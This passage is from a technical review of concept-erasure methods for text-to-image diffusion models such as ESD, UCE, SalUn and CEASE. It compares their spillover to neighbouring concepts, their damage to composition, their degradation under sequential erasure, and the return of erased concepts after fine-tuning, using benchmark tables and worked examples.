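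The attention maps, which show where in the image each word has its effect, fit this result. Before erasure, attention for "wooden" fell on the bench, and afterwards it fell on the bird. A possible reason is that the softmax in cross-attention makes the weights of all the words add up to one at every position in the image, so if "bench" receives less weight, the other words receive more.

It is less clear how much of the leakage comes from damage to the model. The bird may turn wooden because, once the bench is gone, it is the only object left that could be wooden. Comparing the edited model's images with those in which the original model failed to draw the bench would help separate these explanations.

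Saha and colleagues found a second change in attention. In an ordinary model, attention for a word is concentrated when its object appears in the picture and diffuse when it doesn't. After erasure, attention for the target word instead stayed concentrated when the target disappeared and spread into irrelevant areas when the target survived. Methods that left more targets in place also had more diffuse attention on average, but the comparison covers only six methods and doesn't show that diffuse attention causes erasure to fail.

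### Where does a concept end?

Some spillover is desirable. Someone who erases "cat" probably also wants to remove kittens, tabbies and drawings of cats, and an erasure that affected only the exact word would be nearly useless. But the same generalisation can remove tigers too. Heng and Soh saw both wanted and unwanted spillover when they erased Angelina Jolie.

The boundary between an erased concept and its neighbours is a matter of choice, and papers draw it differently. EraseBench counts kittens as cats and beagles as dogs, so it credits a method for removing them, whereas "You Can't Have It Both Ways" counts both as neighbours and penalises their loss. After ESD erased "cat" in EraseBench, accuracy on "kitten" fell from 100% to 29%, which is a success by the first standard and serious damage by the second. Under EraseBench, erasing "bear" should also remove polar bears but spare pandas,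 although both are bears.

Which neighbouring concepts a model should keep matters more when the content is sensitive. Under EraseBench, a model that has erased "nudity" should still be able to generate the Venus de Milo, and one that has erased "protest" should still be able to generate "riot". A company that makes software for young children might want the statue erased too, while a museum would not. ESD doesn't let either of them specify this, because its user supplies only a short phrase and the overlap between gradients determines which other concepts are affected.

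EraseBench's paraphrases let us compare wanted and unwanted spillover. The table shows the percentage of the original model's accuracy that each method removed, calculated from the benchmark's averages. An ideal method would remove 100% for paraphrases and 0% for neighbours.

| Method | Objects: paraphrases | Objects: neighbours | Artists: paraphrases | Artists: neighbours | Pairs: paraphrases | Pairs: neighbours |
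|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 22% | 23% | 42% | 54% | 20% |
| Receler | 78% | 23% | 44% | 67% | 86% | 35% |
| AdvUnlearn | 57% | 24% | 54% | 60% | 69% | 27% |

For objects, ESD removed paraphrases at twice the rate it removed neighbours. Receler removed far more of the paraphrases with almost the same average damage to neighbours, so erasure can spread further to paraphrases without spreading much further to neighbours. For paired words, Receler was better at removal but did more damage.

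For artists, all three methods did more harm to the neighbours (other painters) than to the paraphrases (descriptions of the erased painter's style). ESD removed 42% of the accuracy on neighbours and 23% on paraphrases. The wording of the prompts may explain this. EraseBench describes Van Gogh's style as Post-Impressionist, with thick lines, swirling brushstrokes and vibrant colours, without naming him. This description shares little text with "Van Gogh", while a prompt for Cézanne also contains a painter's name and probably has a similar form to a prompt that names Van Gogh.

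It is also debatable whether those descriptions should stop working. Other painters used thick lines and bright colours, and a user who wants to protect one artist's name may not object to Post-Impressionism in general.

Users can influence where the erasure stops by listing concepts to retain, but this can weaken the erasure. When EraseBench added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the retain list for "cat", images of those animals improved, but cats gradually returned as the list grew. Adding unrelated concepts, such as a house or a boat, didn't prevent the damage to similar animals. The evidence for both results is a set of sample images.

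The replacement concept also affects how far the damage spreads. *SELECT* tested five kinds of replacement on ten targets, with the same erasure method and settings throughout. Replacements that overlapped with the target did relatively little damage but removed the target least well. Distant, unrelated replacements removed it more thoroughly but did the most damage to both neighbours and a wider pool of concepts. This fits the calculation above, since a more distant replacement would usually mean a larger gap $r$ for training to close.

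The replacement that best balanced removal against damage was a sibling of the target, a concept from the same category that lacks the target's defining features. "SELECT" judged this by its own combined score, which depends only on how little damage the erasure does once removal passes a set threshold. A user who cared more about complete removal might rank the replacements differently.

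## Erasing combined concepts and several concepts in turn

Sometimes only a combination of concepts is unwanted. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform that allows pictures of a public figure in generic styles but not in the distinctive style of a protected studio. Erasure would then have to remove the combination while keeping both the figure and the studio's style.

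### Dogs in Van Gogh style

Zhang and colleagues tested 50 such combinations in UnlearnCanvas, whose classifiers recognise both the object and the style of an image. One target was "An image of Dogs in Van Gogh style". After each erasure, they measured accuracy on prompts with the same style but a different object, prompts with the same object but a different style, and all other prompts. The table gives average percentages for five of the nine methods they tested.

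| Method | Combination removed | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | All other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 84.4 |
| UCE | 76.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 |
| EraseDiff | 71.3 | 35.2 | 26.3 | 51.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 47.9 | 10.1 | 56.4 | 81.5 |
| SalUn | 42.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 | 87.3 |

ESD removed the target combination most reliably, but it also removed nearly every other combination with the same style or object. When used to erase dogs in Van Gogh's style, it in effect erased both dogs and Van Gogh's style. In the full grid of 60 styles and 20 objects, 19 other combinations share the target's style and 59 share its object, so erasing one combination also removes most of these 78. The other 1,121 mostly survived.

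The scores in the removal column are less reliable than they look, because Zhang and colleagues counted an image as a success only if the classifiers recognised neither the target object nor the target style. An ordinary photograph of a dog would be exactly what the user wanted, yet it would count as a failure. This rule favours methods that destroy both parts, so it inflates ESD's score and may miss some of SalUn's successes. It may also explain part of the general fall in removal scores, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to combinations being harder to erase.

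### Why one prompt can't mark the boundary

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ESD does badly here because it trains on a single prompt, which defines the scope of the erasure poorly. Suppose, for example, that one entry of the noise prediction for "dogs in Van Gogh style" differs from the empty-prompt prediction by 0.6, with dogs contributing 0.4 and the style 0.2. A third weight affects only the combination and starts at zero. With $\eta = 1$, ESD's target for the sum is −0.6.

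| Contribution | Before | After gradient descent | A narrow solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Van Gogh style | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| The combination alone | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| **Sum** | **0.6** | **−0.6** | **−0.6** |

Both solutions bring the loss to zero, but all three weights affect the sum equally, so gradient descent lowers each by 0.4. This also erases dogs in Picasso's style, and a prompt for cats in Van Gogh's style steers the image away from Van Gogh. To favour the narrow solution, the loss would need extra terms that hold "dogs in Picasso style" and "cats in Van Gogh style" constant.

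*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) criticises ESD and AdvUnlearn for describing the target only in text, and attributes their limits to the gap between text and images. But pictures of a combined concept wouldn't settle whether to erase the combination or its parts, because a picture of a Van Gogh dog, like its text description, includes both a dog and the style.

SalUn has the missing information, in principle, because it trains on a set of images to keep, which can include dogs in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's style. That probably explains why it kept most of the neighbours. But a set of images to keep isn't enough by itself, since EraseDiff also uses one and kept only about a third of the neighbours.

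### Prompts with several objects

Erasure can also go wrong when the target is a single object but the prompt names two. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) shows this with the prompt "An image of a yellow car and a green tree" after "car" was erased. ESD could leave the car in the picture, while a method that edits the encoded prompt removed the car but turned the tree yellow. This is only one illustrated case, but the yellow tree resembles the wooden bird that Saha and colleagues found after erasing "bench".

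In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether erasing a concept also harms combinations unrelated to that concept. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of 16 methods, including ESD but not Selective Amnesia, and ran two benchmarks of harmless prompts. T2I-CompBench++ tests whether colours, textures and shapes end up on the right objects, and whether objects appear in the right numbers and positions. GenEval, which they ran on 12 of the methods, tests similar abilities and also whether single objects and pairs of objects appear.

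The table compares the original model with three of the methods. Higher scores are better.

| Skill | Original | ESD | UCE | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours on the right objects (T2I-CompBench++) | 0.357 | 0.260 | 0.351 | 0.121 |
| Textures on the right objects | 0.397 | 0.342 | 0.420 | 0.121 |
| Shapes on the right objects | 0.326 | 0.356 | 0.378 | 0.181 |
| Positions in the picture | 0.117 | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
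| Counts | 0.449 | 0.405 | 0.430 | 0.220 |
| One object (GenEval) | 0.925 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.328 |
| Two objects | 0.351 | 0.240 | 0.268 | 0.035 |
| Relative position | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Counting | 0.281 | 0.209 | 0.288 | 0.097 |

After ESD, the model could still draw single objects but was much worse at combining them. Its score for one object fell by 2%, while its score for two objects fell by 32%. If each object in a pair had only a 2% higher chance of going missing, the two-object score would have fallen by about 5%. Colour binding fell by 27% and counting by 10% or 26%, depending on the benchmark. The fall in relative position means little, because the original model almost never got it right (the scores are consistent with 13 correct images out of 400 before the erasure and 9 after).

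FID on COCO captions barely reflected these changes, moving from 17.87 to 17.96. Komaei Koma and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 200 prompts for nudity into harmless ones, such as "a man" in place of "a naked man". ESD's score on these fell by 9%, a smaller drop than for colour binding in pictures unrelated to nudity. One possible cause is drift in the empty-prompt prediction.

SalUn was the best method at preserving the neighbours of an erased style-object combination, but it did far worse than ESD here. A set of images to preserve can cover every combination in a small benchmark, but only a tiny fraction of what ordinary Stable Diffusion can generate.

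In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, thorough removal of nudity didn't require damage to composition, although they conclude that effective removal consistently causes it. ESD and UCE removed nudity from almost the same share of images (93.0% and 93.5%), but ESD's average on the composition benchmark T2I-CompBench++ fell by 10.5% while UCE's rose by 1.2%. The methods that damaged composition most removed all the nudity, but a method called ACE removed 99.5% with no change in that average.

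### How small shifts add up

Requests to erase concepts rarely arrive all at once. An artist may complain one month and an actor the next, and the simplest response is to run the erasure again on the model produced by the previous erasure.

Each erasure slightly shifts the predictions for other prompts whose gradients overlap with the target's. The total shift after many erasures depends on the size of each shift and how closely their directions align. For example, if 100 erasures each shift an unrelated prediction by 0.1, the total is 10 if all the shifts point the same way, but only $0.1\times\sqrt{100} = 1$ if they are all perpendicular to one another.

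ESD has no term to correct an accumulated shift. If each run uses the previous run's result as its frozen copy, any damage in that copy carries over, and the original model is no longer used in training. The new loss also has no term for earlier targets, so nothing keeps them erased.

Lee and colleagues measured the accumulation in the weights, using Concept Ablation and a later method called Sculpting Memory. Let $d$ be the distance between the edited and original weights, and $L$ the model's loss on the concepts to keep. A second-order approximation gives

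$$|\Delta L| \le \|\nabla L\|\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\|\,d^2$$

where $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss at the original weights and $H$ describes its curvature. Doubling the distance doubles the first term and quadruples the second. This is only a ceiling, since a model can move a long way in a harmless direction.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the distance from the original model grew with each erasure in a sequence. It stayed nearly constant when they instead restarted from the original model each time and erased all the targets so far together. After six concepts, the sequentially erased model had drifted much further even though both procedures had taken about 2,100 updates, so extra training wasn't the reason. Lee and colleagues don't know what keeps the jointly erased model close to the original.

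Restarting from the original model at each new request preserves other concepts better but takes more computation, because all the earlier concepts must be erased again. Handling 12 requests this way requires $1+2+\dots+12 = 78$ concept erasures instead of 12.

### Six styles in a row

Zhang and colleagues erased six styles one after another and tested the model after each. The table gives retention in percent, averaged over accuracy on the remaining styles and on objects.

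| Method | 1 erased | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 77.5 | 52.9 | 36.0 | 24.9 | 18.7 | 13.0 |
| UCE | 81.4 | 29.4 | 18.7 | 15.3 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| SalUn | 85.4 | 80.3 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 97.2 | 93.4 | 84.5 | 79.3 | 71.4 | 60.5 |

ESD declined steadily, with each erasure after the first removing between 25% and 32% of the remaining accuracy. UCE collapsed at the second erasure and EraseDiff at the third, when its retention fell from 89.4% to 14.4%. A good score after one or two erasures therefore doesn't guarantee a good score after the next.

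Earlier targets also began to return as more styles were erased. The classifier recognised ESD's first target in no images right after its erasure, but in 5% after three erasures, 13% after four and 25% after six. By the end, it recognised the second target in 21% of images. For SalUn's first target, the recognition rate rose from 16% to 36%, while UCE's first target showed no such return.

Zhang and colleagues call this a rebound and take it as a sign that the knowledge was still in the model, which would fit the return of erased concepts after ordinary fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues moved the weights gradually from the original model to one edited with Concept Ablation, and found that many targets looked unchanged until a threshold and then vanished abruptly. This may help explain the rebound, since a model just past such a threshold might need only a small weight change to cross back.

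Some of the rebound may be an artifact of the classifier, which must assign a label even to a ruined image. By the sixth erasure, ESD's model was failing on most prompts, and one of the six styles was Abstractionism, which an image without clear content could easily resemble. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one set of six styles, so the exact figures may depend on which styles they chose and the order in which they erased them.

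### Longer tests of ESD

*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* tested a more varied sequence of ten targets, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, golf balls and Van Gogh's style, and averaged the results over five orders. A vision-language model judged the images. The table gives the percentage of correct images for concepts related to the targets and for unrelated prompts.

| Method | Related, after 1 | After 5 | After 10 | Unrelated, after 1 | After 5 | After 10 |
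|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 60 | 30 | 13 | 75 | 35 | 15 |
| ESD-x | 55 | 29 | 9 | 77 | 28 | 8 |
| Concept Ablation | 73 | 58 | 34 | 84 | 64 | 34 |
| LACU | 84 | 80 | 72 | 89 | 87 | 87 |

Both versions of ESD collapsed, so choosing which layers to train offers little protection over a long sequence of erasures. After one erasure, concepts related to the target were damaged much more than unrelated ones, but by the tenth the difference had almost disappeared. The damage evidently spreads to unrelated concepts as erasures continue.

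LACU, the paper's own method, did much better and still removed its targets in 90% of cases. Like ESD, it trains on noise predictions. For each prompt about the target, a language model generates ten replacements that keep the rest of the scene. LACU picks the one whose noise predictions are closest to the original prompt's, so that training has to change as little as possible. "An Apple logo engraved on a silver laptop lid" becomes a tech company's logo on the same lid, and a sliced apple on a cutting board becomes a sliced red fruit.

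LACU uses the same distance to find the ten concepts nearest to the target and replays those, along with some random prompts. It also penalises movement of every weight equally. In a separate run, retention of related concepts after ten erasures fell from 74% to 61% without the penalty, and to 39% without the replay. Selective Amnesia also combines replay with a weight penalty, but LACU mostly replays the target's neighbours. This comparison does not include Selective Amnesia.

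### Interference between successive edits

The October 2026 paper *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* extends the test to 100 erasures. Its method, CEASE, involves no training. It builds on SPEED, which calculates a change to the cross-attention value matrices directly. Each change has the form $\alpha_i\beta_i^\top$, where $\beta_i$ determines how strongly a text vector $c$ triggers edit $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the edit then pushes the result. After $N$ edits, the squared size of the total push on $c$ is

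$$\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i(\beta_i\cdot c)\Big\|^2 = \sum_i(\beta_i\cdot c)^2\|\alpha_i\|^2 + \sum_{i\ne j}(\beta_i\cdot c)(\beta_j\cdot c)(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)$$

With 100 edits, the first sum has 100 terms and the second has 9,900. The second sum, which contains the interference between edits, can therefore dominate. CEASE restricts it in two ways:

- **A fixed replacement.** Every erased celebrity becomes "person", so each edit can disturb that word again, along with any prompt whose text vector resembles it. CEASE requires each edit to leave the vector for "person" unaffected.
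- **New directions.** When past edits already have a large effect on the current target, CEASE removes from the new edit the main directions in which those edits pushed. This makes $\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j$ small.

The main test erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one after another, and checked 100 others. It used a vision-language model to identify the person in each image. The baseline was ESD-x with the paper's shortened training schedule.

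| Model | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 |
| ESD-x | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 |

After 100 rounds, ESD's erasure was no longer selective. Recognition fell to 26% of its original level for the erased celebrities and to 18% for the others. When the targets were objects and characters, it fell to about 35% for both targets and non-targets.

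CEASE's retention of the other celebrities was 53 points higher than ESD's. SPEED is a better comparison for judging the two constraints, because the rest of the method is the same. Together, the constraints raised retention by 11.5 points but slightly weakened erasure. Either constraint alone provided most of the gain.

The ESD figures may be unreliable. When the paper repeated the test on version 1.5, which has the same architecture as 1.4, the judge still recognised 79.2% of the erased celebrities and 58.2% of the others. The models are nearly identical, so such a large difference from the 1.4 results suggests that the outcome depends heavily on details of the run. CEASE did less well on version 2.1, where it left 34.2% of the erased celebrities recognisable, against 12.2% for SPEED, and kept slightly fewer of the others (69.6% against 72.0%).

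Interference in the value matrices also can't fully explain the loss of image quality. On ordinary captions, UCE ended with slightly less interference than CEASE but made far worse pictures. A single gradient step on ESD-x's value matrices has the same form as one of these edits, so the same arithmetic applies to it, but the paper leaves the extension to trained methods for future work.

### Domain manifold unlearning

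Xiao and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, combine the two problems by erasing one object in several styles, one style after another. Their method, Domain Manifold Unlearning (DMU), adds a target for the network's internal activity, so it isn't behaviour-only.

To erase cats in Van Gogh's style, DMU needs labelled images of cats in forbidden styles, cats in permitted styles, and other objects. It records the activity at the narrowest part of the U-Net and averages it over the image, which gives a vector $f$ of 1,280 numbers. A running average of these vectors for permitted cats, $\mu$, serves as a reference for what a cat looks like inside the network. The internal loss is

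$$L_u = \begin{cases} -\cos(\mu, f) & \text{for cats in permitted styles}\\ +\cos(\mu, f) & \text{for cats in forbidden styles}\end{cases}$$

Minimising it pulls permitted cats towards the reference and pushes forbidden ones away. The ordinary diffusion loss on permitted cats and other objects preserves the rest. In the toy example with dogs and Van Gogh, these extra images would favour the narrow solution.

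Xiao and colleagues used UnlearnCanvas and the same six styles as Zhang and colleagues, and averaged the results over six objects. The comparison includes a method by Lee and colleagues, which removes the part of each update that would affect concepts with similar text. The table gives percentages after all six erasures.

| Method | Forbidden combinations removed | Same object, permitted styles | Other objects | Styles |
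|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 | 11.9 | 24.0 | 94.0 |
| EraseDiff | 99.2 | 14.8 | 19.0 | 24.9 |
| Lee and colleagues' projection | 56.3 | 72.1 | 91.6 | 97.1 |
| DMU | 91.1 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 88.9 |

DMU kept 72 points more than ESD on the same object in permitted styles and 59 points more on other objects. ESD did preserve styles, though not objects. This may be because the test's six targets all contain the same object, each in a different style, so ESD trained against the object six times and against each style only once.

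DMU's advantage over ESD doesn't come from the internal target alone, because DMU trained on labelled examples of what to keep, while ESD received only text. EraseDiff also uses such examples and still collapsed, so having them doesn't seem to be enough. When all six styles were erased at once, removing DMU's internal loss on permitted images lowered accuracy on them from 89.4% to 38.2%, while removing the diffusion loss lowered it only to 79.5%. The internal loss therefore accounted for much of DMU's accuracy on permitted images, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test an equivalent loss on noise predictions with the same images.

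Some of the baseline results are also doubtful. Two methods in the all-at-once comparison have identical scores to two decimal places on four measures, which looks like a copying error. The projection method did well here after six erasures, yet in the CEASE experiment it left none of the 100 other celebrities recognisable. The two experiments used different numbers of erasures and different training settings, so neither result is enough to judge how well the method works.

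## Whether the concept is gone or only avoided

An edited model still produces an image when a prompt names the erased concept. It may have lost the ability to draw the concept, or it may have kept that ability and learned to draw something else in response to the name. The usual removal scores can't distinguish these cases because they only measure whether the concept is missing from the image.

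### What appears in place of the target

In UnlearnCanvas, Zhang and colleagues found that ESD usually replaced an erased object with "Sea" or "Trees". With SalUn, the most common replacement varied by target, and 11 different objects were the most common replacement for at least one target. Unlearning accuracy doesn't distinguish between replacements. If the target is "dog", a clear picture of a cat, a picture of waves and plain static all count as successes.

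The score can therefore depend on whether ESD's usual replacement, the sea, happens to be the object being erased. "Sea" is one of the benchmark's 20 objects, and ESD's unlearning accuracy for it was unusually low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the edited model's pictures still looked like waves. The same pictures would have counted as successes for any of the other 19 objects.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* reports a similar result for styles. ESD models prompted for Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh produced pictures with no recognisable style, and their unlearning accuracy was 100%.

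### Comparison with a model that never saw the target

To judge whether a replacement is right, we need a standard for what the prompt should produce. One standard is the output of a retain-only model, which has never seen the target. Training one for Stable Diffusion would mean repeating the full training run.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* uses a version that takes less compute. Its unedited model is Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on all of UnlearnCanvas, and its retain-only models are trained without the images in the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. When prompted for Van Gogh, the retain-only models produced images in a wrong but consistent style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy patterns in the background. Models trained with different random seeds produced much the same wrong style.

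The paper measures the distance from this behaviour with a metric called FADE, short for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence. (The video erasure method called FADE is unrelated.) If $p_r$ is the retain-only model's distribution of images for the prompt $c$, and $p_u$ is the edited model's, then

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x|c)}{p_u(x|c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x|c)}{p_r(x|c)}\right]$$

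The first term measures how much more probable the retain-only model's images are under that model than under the edited one. The second term swaps the two models. Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so FADE is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose neither the retain-only model nor the edited model ever draws a Monet. For the prompt "Monet", the retain-only model produces a wavy style 90% of the time and a plain picture 10%, while the edited model does the reverse. Both have an unlearning accuracy of 100%, but the FADE between them is $2 \times (0.9 - 0.1)\ln 9 \approx 3.5$.

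For a diffusion model these probabilities are too expensive to compute exactly, so the paper estimates them from noise errors:

$$\log\frac{p_r(x|c)}{p_u(x|c)} \approx \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\sum_t \gamma_t\left(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_u(x_t,c,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\epsilon_r(x_t,c,t)\|^2\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_u$ and $\epsilon_r$ are the two models' noise predictions, and $\gamma_t$ is a weight for each of 100 time steps. An image counts as less probable under the edited model if that model is worse at predicting the noise added to the image.

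The table gives unlearning accuracy in percent and the FADE distance from a retain-only model. The second row compares two retain-only models with different seeds.

| Model | Monet: accuracy | Monet: FADE | Van Gogh: accuracy | Van Gogh: FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 84.4 | 0 | 108.2 |
| Retain-only | 100 | 0.27 | 99 | 1.92 |
| ESD | 100 | 180.9 | 100 | 209.4 |
| EraseDiff | 99 | 334.7 | 98 | 327.8 |
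| SalUn | 74 | 214.6 | 26 | 216.9 |

By this measure, the model was about twice as far from one with no knowledge of Monet after ESD as it was before, when it could still imitate his style. Results for Picasso were similar (86.0 before ESD and 176.3 after).

The size of these numbers is somewhat suspect. SalUn's model still produced a recognisable Van Gogh in 74% of its images, yet its FADE score was double the unedited model's. FADE must be measuring changes that have little to do with whether the target is present, and general damage to the model is an obvious candidate. Computing FADE on styles not targeted for erasure, which the paper suggests as a measure of retention, would help check this.

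The approximation may also make ESD look worse than it is. It assumes that the gap between the true log-probability and its bound is similar for both models. But ESD deliberately trains the model to predict the wrong noise for the target prompt, so the model's errors on that prompt could be large even for images it generated itself. The second term could then be negative, which a real divergence cannot be. The paper attributes negative values to sampling noise and takes the absolute value of each term, so a systematic failure of the approximation would add to the score.

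The retain-only models may also have learned the three artists' styles. If they too started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, as seems likely, they had already learned from real paintings by all three artists and had missed only the benchmark's versions of their styles. The wavy blue pictures might even reflect what was learned from Van Gogh's paintings. A shared starting point would also help explain why two retain-only models differ by only 0.27.

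### Does suppression need to look like ignorance?

Gandikota and colleagues weren't trying to match a model trained only on the retained data. They distinguish their problem from simulating the removal of a known training item, because a model may have learned nudity or a painter's style from a large and unknown part of its data. For an illustrator who wants the imitations to stop, a prompt that yields the wrong style is no better than one that yields no style. A retain-only model could even be worse for the illustrator if its output happened to resemble their style.

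The retain-only standard matters more to someone who wants their photographs deleted from the training data, since that request concerns what the model learned from them. It also matters if the erasure should stay private. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* points out that anyone could tell that a model had erased Van Gogh because his name, unlike others, produces pictures without a style. The paper calls this a Streisand effect, in which hiding something draws attention to it. That would be a serious drawback for private individuals who asked for removal, but hardly one for a company that openly bans nudity.

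The paper also applies its standard to language models. It counts a refusal to answer as a failure, because a model that had never seen the facts would probably have guessed. Many users would prefer the refusal. FADE measures how much a model differs from one that never saw the erased material, and whether a small difference counts as success depends on the purpose of the erasure.

*Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) proposes a different ideal, the original model's marginal distribution, which is the mixture of images produced by averaging over all prompts. Its method trains the edited model towards this mixture, which the paper identifies as the closest distribution to the original that is independent of the concept. An empty prompt approximates the same mixture, so the ideal resembles ESD's target with $\eta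 = 0$. A model that met it perfectly could still do badly on FADE, because the retain-only models gave unfamiliar names a style of their own. Selective Amnesia with a surrogate such as "a middle aged man" could also do badly, even though Heng and Soh start their derivation from the retain-only model.

### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an erasure could work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the prompt "church" no longer steers the picture towards a church, but the model may still be able to draw one. In "destruction-based removal", the prompt still steers towards churches, but the model has become unlikely to produce them, so it draws something similar instead.

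ESD's design suggests that it teaches the model to avoid the concept, since its loss covers only the target prompt. For comparison, Lu and colleagues tested gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the target less likely. They also tested task vectors, which involve training a model to draw the target more often and then moving the original weights in the opposite direction.

The results are averages over ten objects and three art styles. In the table, the CLIP column gives the similarity between the images and the target's name, and the other columns give classifier accuracy in percent.

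| Method | Target recognised | CLIP similarity to target | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.1 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 20.9 | 70.4 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 22.4 | 75.0 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 23.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 24.3 | 52.2 |

Gradient ascent removed the target more thoroughly according to the classifier, and Lu and colleagues' other tests supported this. But its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 19 points lower than ESD-x's. Lu and colleagues suggest that lowering the likelihood of one concept also distorts the model's likelihoods for others. Some of the apparent removal may be general damage, since a model that fails on nearly half of all unrelated prompts will also fail on some target prompts for the same reason.

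The CLIP column seems to contradict the classifier, because gradient ascent's images had the highest CLIP similarity to the target's name. This makes sense if gradient ascent pushes each concept to a close substitute, which the classifier doesn't recognize as the target but CLIP still scores as similar. Lu and colleagues saw the same difference between methods when they tracked the images through training. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent replacement, while ESD's replacements varied more and resembled what the model generates without a prompt. Strengthening the ESD edit didn't move its replacements much further from the original concept.

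That last result is a little surprising, because ESD's target lies beyond the empty-prompt prediction, away from the concept. Training may stop short of the target, or the overshoot may matter less once the sampler has combined dozens of predictions.

A consistent replacement is weak evidence of removal, though. Selective Amnesia produces one because the user chooses the replacement, regardless of what the model retains. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can also give consistent replacements and that their distinction is "not absolute". For example, task vectors looked like removal in some of their tests and like avoidance in others.

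Erased concepts can often be recovered from edited models. However, in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found limited recovery for most styles. They also caution that some of what reappears may come from the test itself.

### Concepts that return after harmless training

Ordinary use also provides evidence, because people who download an open model often train it further, for instance to teach it what their own dog looks like. If an erased concept returns after training on pictures that don't contain it, the model probably still had it.

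In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned each edited model on randomly chosen concepts of the same kind as the target. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often the erased concept appeared before and after this fine-tuning, in percent. A different automatic judge did the counting for each row.

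| Erased | ESD | EraseDiff | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.1 → 0.4 |
| Cars, ships and birds | 19.2 → 99.0 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 2.3 → 3.0 |
| Four kinds of unsafe content | 54.7 → 84.0 | 31.7 → 87.6 | 64.9 → 67.0 |
| Iron Man | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Fine-tuning almost completely undid ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects. These cases were demanding because ESD had to erase several concepts at once, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that more came back as the number of erased concepts grew. They didn't see this effect with the other six methods. When Iron Man was the only concept erased, fine-tuning brought him back in only a tenth of ESD's images.

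UCE barely changed in any row. Suriyakumar and colleagues think this is because UCE maps a name directly to a broader concept in the cross-attention weights. This stability matters little for unsafe content, though, because UCE had left most of that content in place.

They also found that some fine-tuned models drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in response to "airplane". These included some models trained with ESD.

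George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tested models that each had one concept erased, some of them with Selective Amnesia. They fine-tuned each model on ten other concepts in turn, using 50 generated images per concept and eight passes over each set. When the erased concept was golf balls, the other ten ranged from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. To keep the erased concept out of the training images, they used negative prompts for closely related concepts and a classifier to discard images that still contained it.

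The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives classifier accuracy on prompts for the target. Each pair below shows the percentage before and after fine-tuning, and a dash means the supplement has no result.

| Erased concept | Original model | ESD | Selective Amnesia | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98 | 0 → 54 | – | 1 → 11 |
| Dog | 100 | 18 → 100 | – | 0 → 5 |
| Van Gogh's style | 98 | 8 → 44 | – | 31 → 53 |
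| Brad Pitt | 68 | 3 → 54 | 6 → 33 | 4 → 24 |
| Angelina Jolie | 92 | 8 → 52 | 34 → 61 | 34 → 36 |
| Nudity | 95 | 24 → 73 | 64 → 94 | – |

Every concept that ESD had erased came back to a large extent. Golf balls had reached 34% after four of the ten concepts and 53% after seven, and the last three added almost nothing. The fairest comparison with Selective Amnesia is Brad Pitt, because both methods had nearly removed him. He returned less often with Selective Amnesia. Fine-tuning brought nudity in Selective Amnesia's model back to the original model's level.

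The result for Van Gogh is harder to interpret than the one for golf balls. The training styles included Neo-Impressionism, Expressionism and a "vivid and expressive landscape" style, so the model could have learned something new that the classifier labelled as Van Gogh. Fine-tuning a retain-only model in the same way would show how much of the return of Van Gogh's style comes from the new pictures.

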